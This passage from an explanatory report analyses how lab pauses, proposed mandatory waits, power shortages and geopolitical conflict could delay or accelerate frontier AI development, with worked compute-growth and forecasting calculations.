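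Anthropic's delay is longer. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and security first, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research runs continue and that Anthropic may extend the delay in January.

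At fivefold growth a year, training compute normally rises by 5 percent in 11 days, 6 percent in two weeks and 20 percent in six weeks. These figures are upper limits on the growth lost to each pause, because other work continued. OpenAI still described a "real competitive cost" from its September pause, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Six weeks can matter between rivals, since Amodei estimates that leading American companies are at most a few months apart, but a delay that short would not be visible in an 80-year record of computing.

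Outsiders also can't confirm how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have been about to spend that time on later stages of training anyway. However, Tech Trenches found the delay mentioned in the share prospectus that Anthropic filed in October. False statements there would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did move the date.

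A lab can recover part of a pause if it continues to receive new chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for this catch-up. With time measured in years from the start of the pause, and γ as the growth rate of research capacity, it becomes:

- e^(γ × new date) = e^(γ × old date) + e^(γ × length of pause) − 1

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses an illustrative scenario in which research capacity doubles every year. A six-month pause would then cause a 3.3-month delay to a milestone due one year after the pause began, and a 1.7-month delay to one due after two years. A six-week pause would delay a milestone due after one year by about three weeks.

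If the supply of chips keeps growing while training is paused, the pause is a temporary deviation. If the supply also stopped growing, the pause would be a level shift, and every later milestone would arrive late by the full length of the pause. A pause meant to cause a lasting delay therefore has to limit computing as well as training. The AI Futures Project warns that chips left idle under an international agreement could lead to very rapid progress once the agreement ends.

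### Calls for a longer slowdown

In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics said the employees were naive about China and were asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. In September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI to improve more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

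Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes laws to enforce this. It calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

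A wait imposed on each new model could delay AI more than a single pause because it lowers the growth rate. Suppose a new model arrives every six months and can't help build its successor until the wait is over. If all progress depended on that help, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 8 percent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 33 to 49 percent. A goal four years away would then arrive about four months late with the shorter wait and 16 to 24 months late with the longer one. The real delays would be smaller, since researchers could continue with older models and their own ideas.

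OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. Unlike a pause with a fixed end date, such a limit would last until the safety problem was solved, so nobody can calculate the delay in advance.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a unilateral pause of several years would probably move the leading work to China instead of stopping it.

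### Electricity as a limit on growth

A shortage of electricity would slow growth without any dramatic event. Training compute grows fivefold a year, while each year leading chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient and training runs become 40 percent longer. The power needed for the largest run therefore has to grow about 2.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.4).

Power needs grew more slowly in earlier years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the largest systems' power needs had doubled every year. It projected that the leading system would need 9 gigawatts by 2030, about as much as nine large nuclear reactors produce, up from 0.3 gigawatts in March 2025.

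If run lengths stopped growing and power for the largest run rose by only 50 percent a year, training compute would grow 2.1-fold a year (1.5 × 1.4). A tenfold increase would take 3.1 years instead of 1.4. With no extra power, it would take almost seven years. Developers can partly avoid this limit by spreading a run across several sites or building their own gas generators, so growth is more likely to slow than to stop completely.

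A distant war could also make data centres harder to build. According to the historian Chris Miller, as reported in UDN's *嗅到煙硝味 美中已摩拳擦掌*, Beijing believes that expensive diesel has added to American inflation during the long Iran war, and that higher interest rates and public opposition are holding back American data centres. Even so, AI computing capacity has kept growing quickly.

### How forecasters allow for disruption

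Some forecasters leave out disruption. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), an economic model of how people save when they expect powerful AI, takes their beliefs about when it will arrive as given. In the model, AI arrives after a series of technical breakthroughs, each with some chance of happening in any month. The paper acknowledges that investment and government policy probably affect the pace, but leaves them out to keep the model simple. That is reasonable for a study of saving, but the resulting dates don't account for wars or pauses.

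Other forecasts, such as the AI Futures Project's 2026 dates, apply only if nothing slows development. If governments adopted the pause that Lifland recommends, AI would arrive later than those dates, but that would not show the forecast was wrong. Whitfill and colleagues instead model a slowdown, but they don't estimate how likely it is.

Forecasters can also adjust a model's date for outside events. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published "all-things-considered" dates with *AI 2027* that allowed for factors such as geopolitics and the economy. Such adjustments can make a forecast earlier as well as later. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on whether computers could have minds, some respondents cited a possible race between the United States and China as a factor in their timelines, and some thought that US government actions had brought AI closer.

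Including the chance of a war in a forecast moves the average date much more than the median. Suppose, as an example, that the chance of a war that destroys Taiwan's plants is 2 percent a year, and that such a war would delay AI by five years. The chance of such a war within ten years is then 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰), which adds about 11 months to the average date. The median barely moves, because in 82 percent of cases there is no war. A median date can therefore be a good forecast even if it barely reflects a small chance of a very long delay.

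### Whether war or rivalry would speed AI up

Rivalry may well speed up AI. Fear of the Soviet Union led the US government to rescue MIT's Whirlwind computer and fund SAGE, and governments now see AI as vital to their security. If a government doubled the budget for the largest training runs, and developers could buy twice as many chips, the developers would gain about five months, which is as much as they would lose if their training compute were halved.

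Rivalry can also hold countries back. Miller reports in *The chip war's next battleground* that the US government severely restricted Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad in November 2026. According to UDN, these data centres and smuggled chips may provide more than half of the computing power that Chinese companies use. If a Chinese developer's training compute also grew fivefold a year, losing half of its computing power would set it back by about five months.

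In a war over Taiwan, governments could offer ten times the usual price for chips, but this would mostly determine who got the few still being made in other countries. They could have more effect by taking over existing chips. A developer that uses a tenth of its chips for its largest training run could make that run five times as big by taking chips from its customers and its other research. That increase equals a full year's growth at the current rate, so the largest runs might continue to grow for the first year or so of a war, while everyone else had less computing power.
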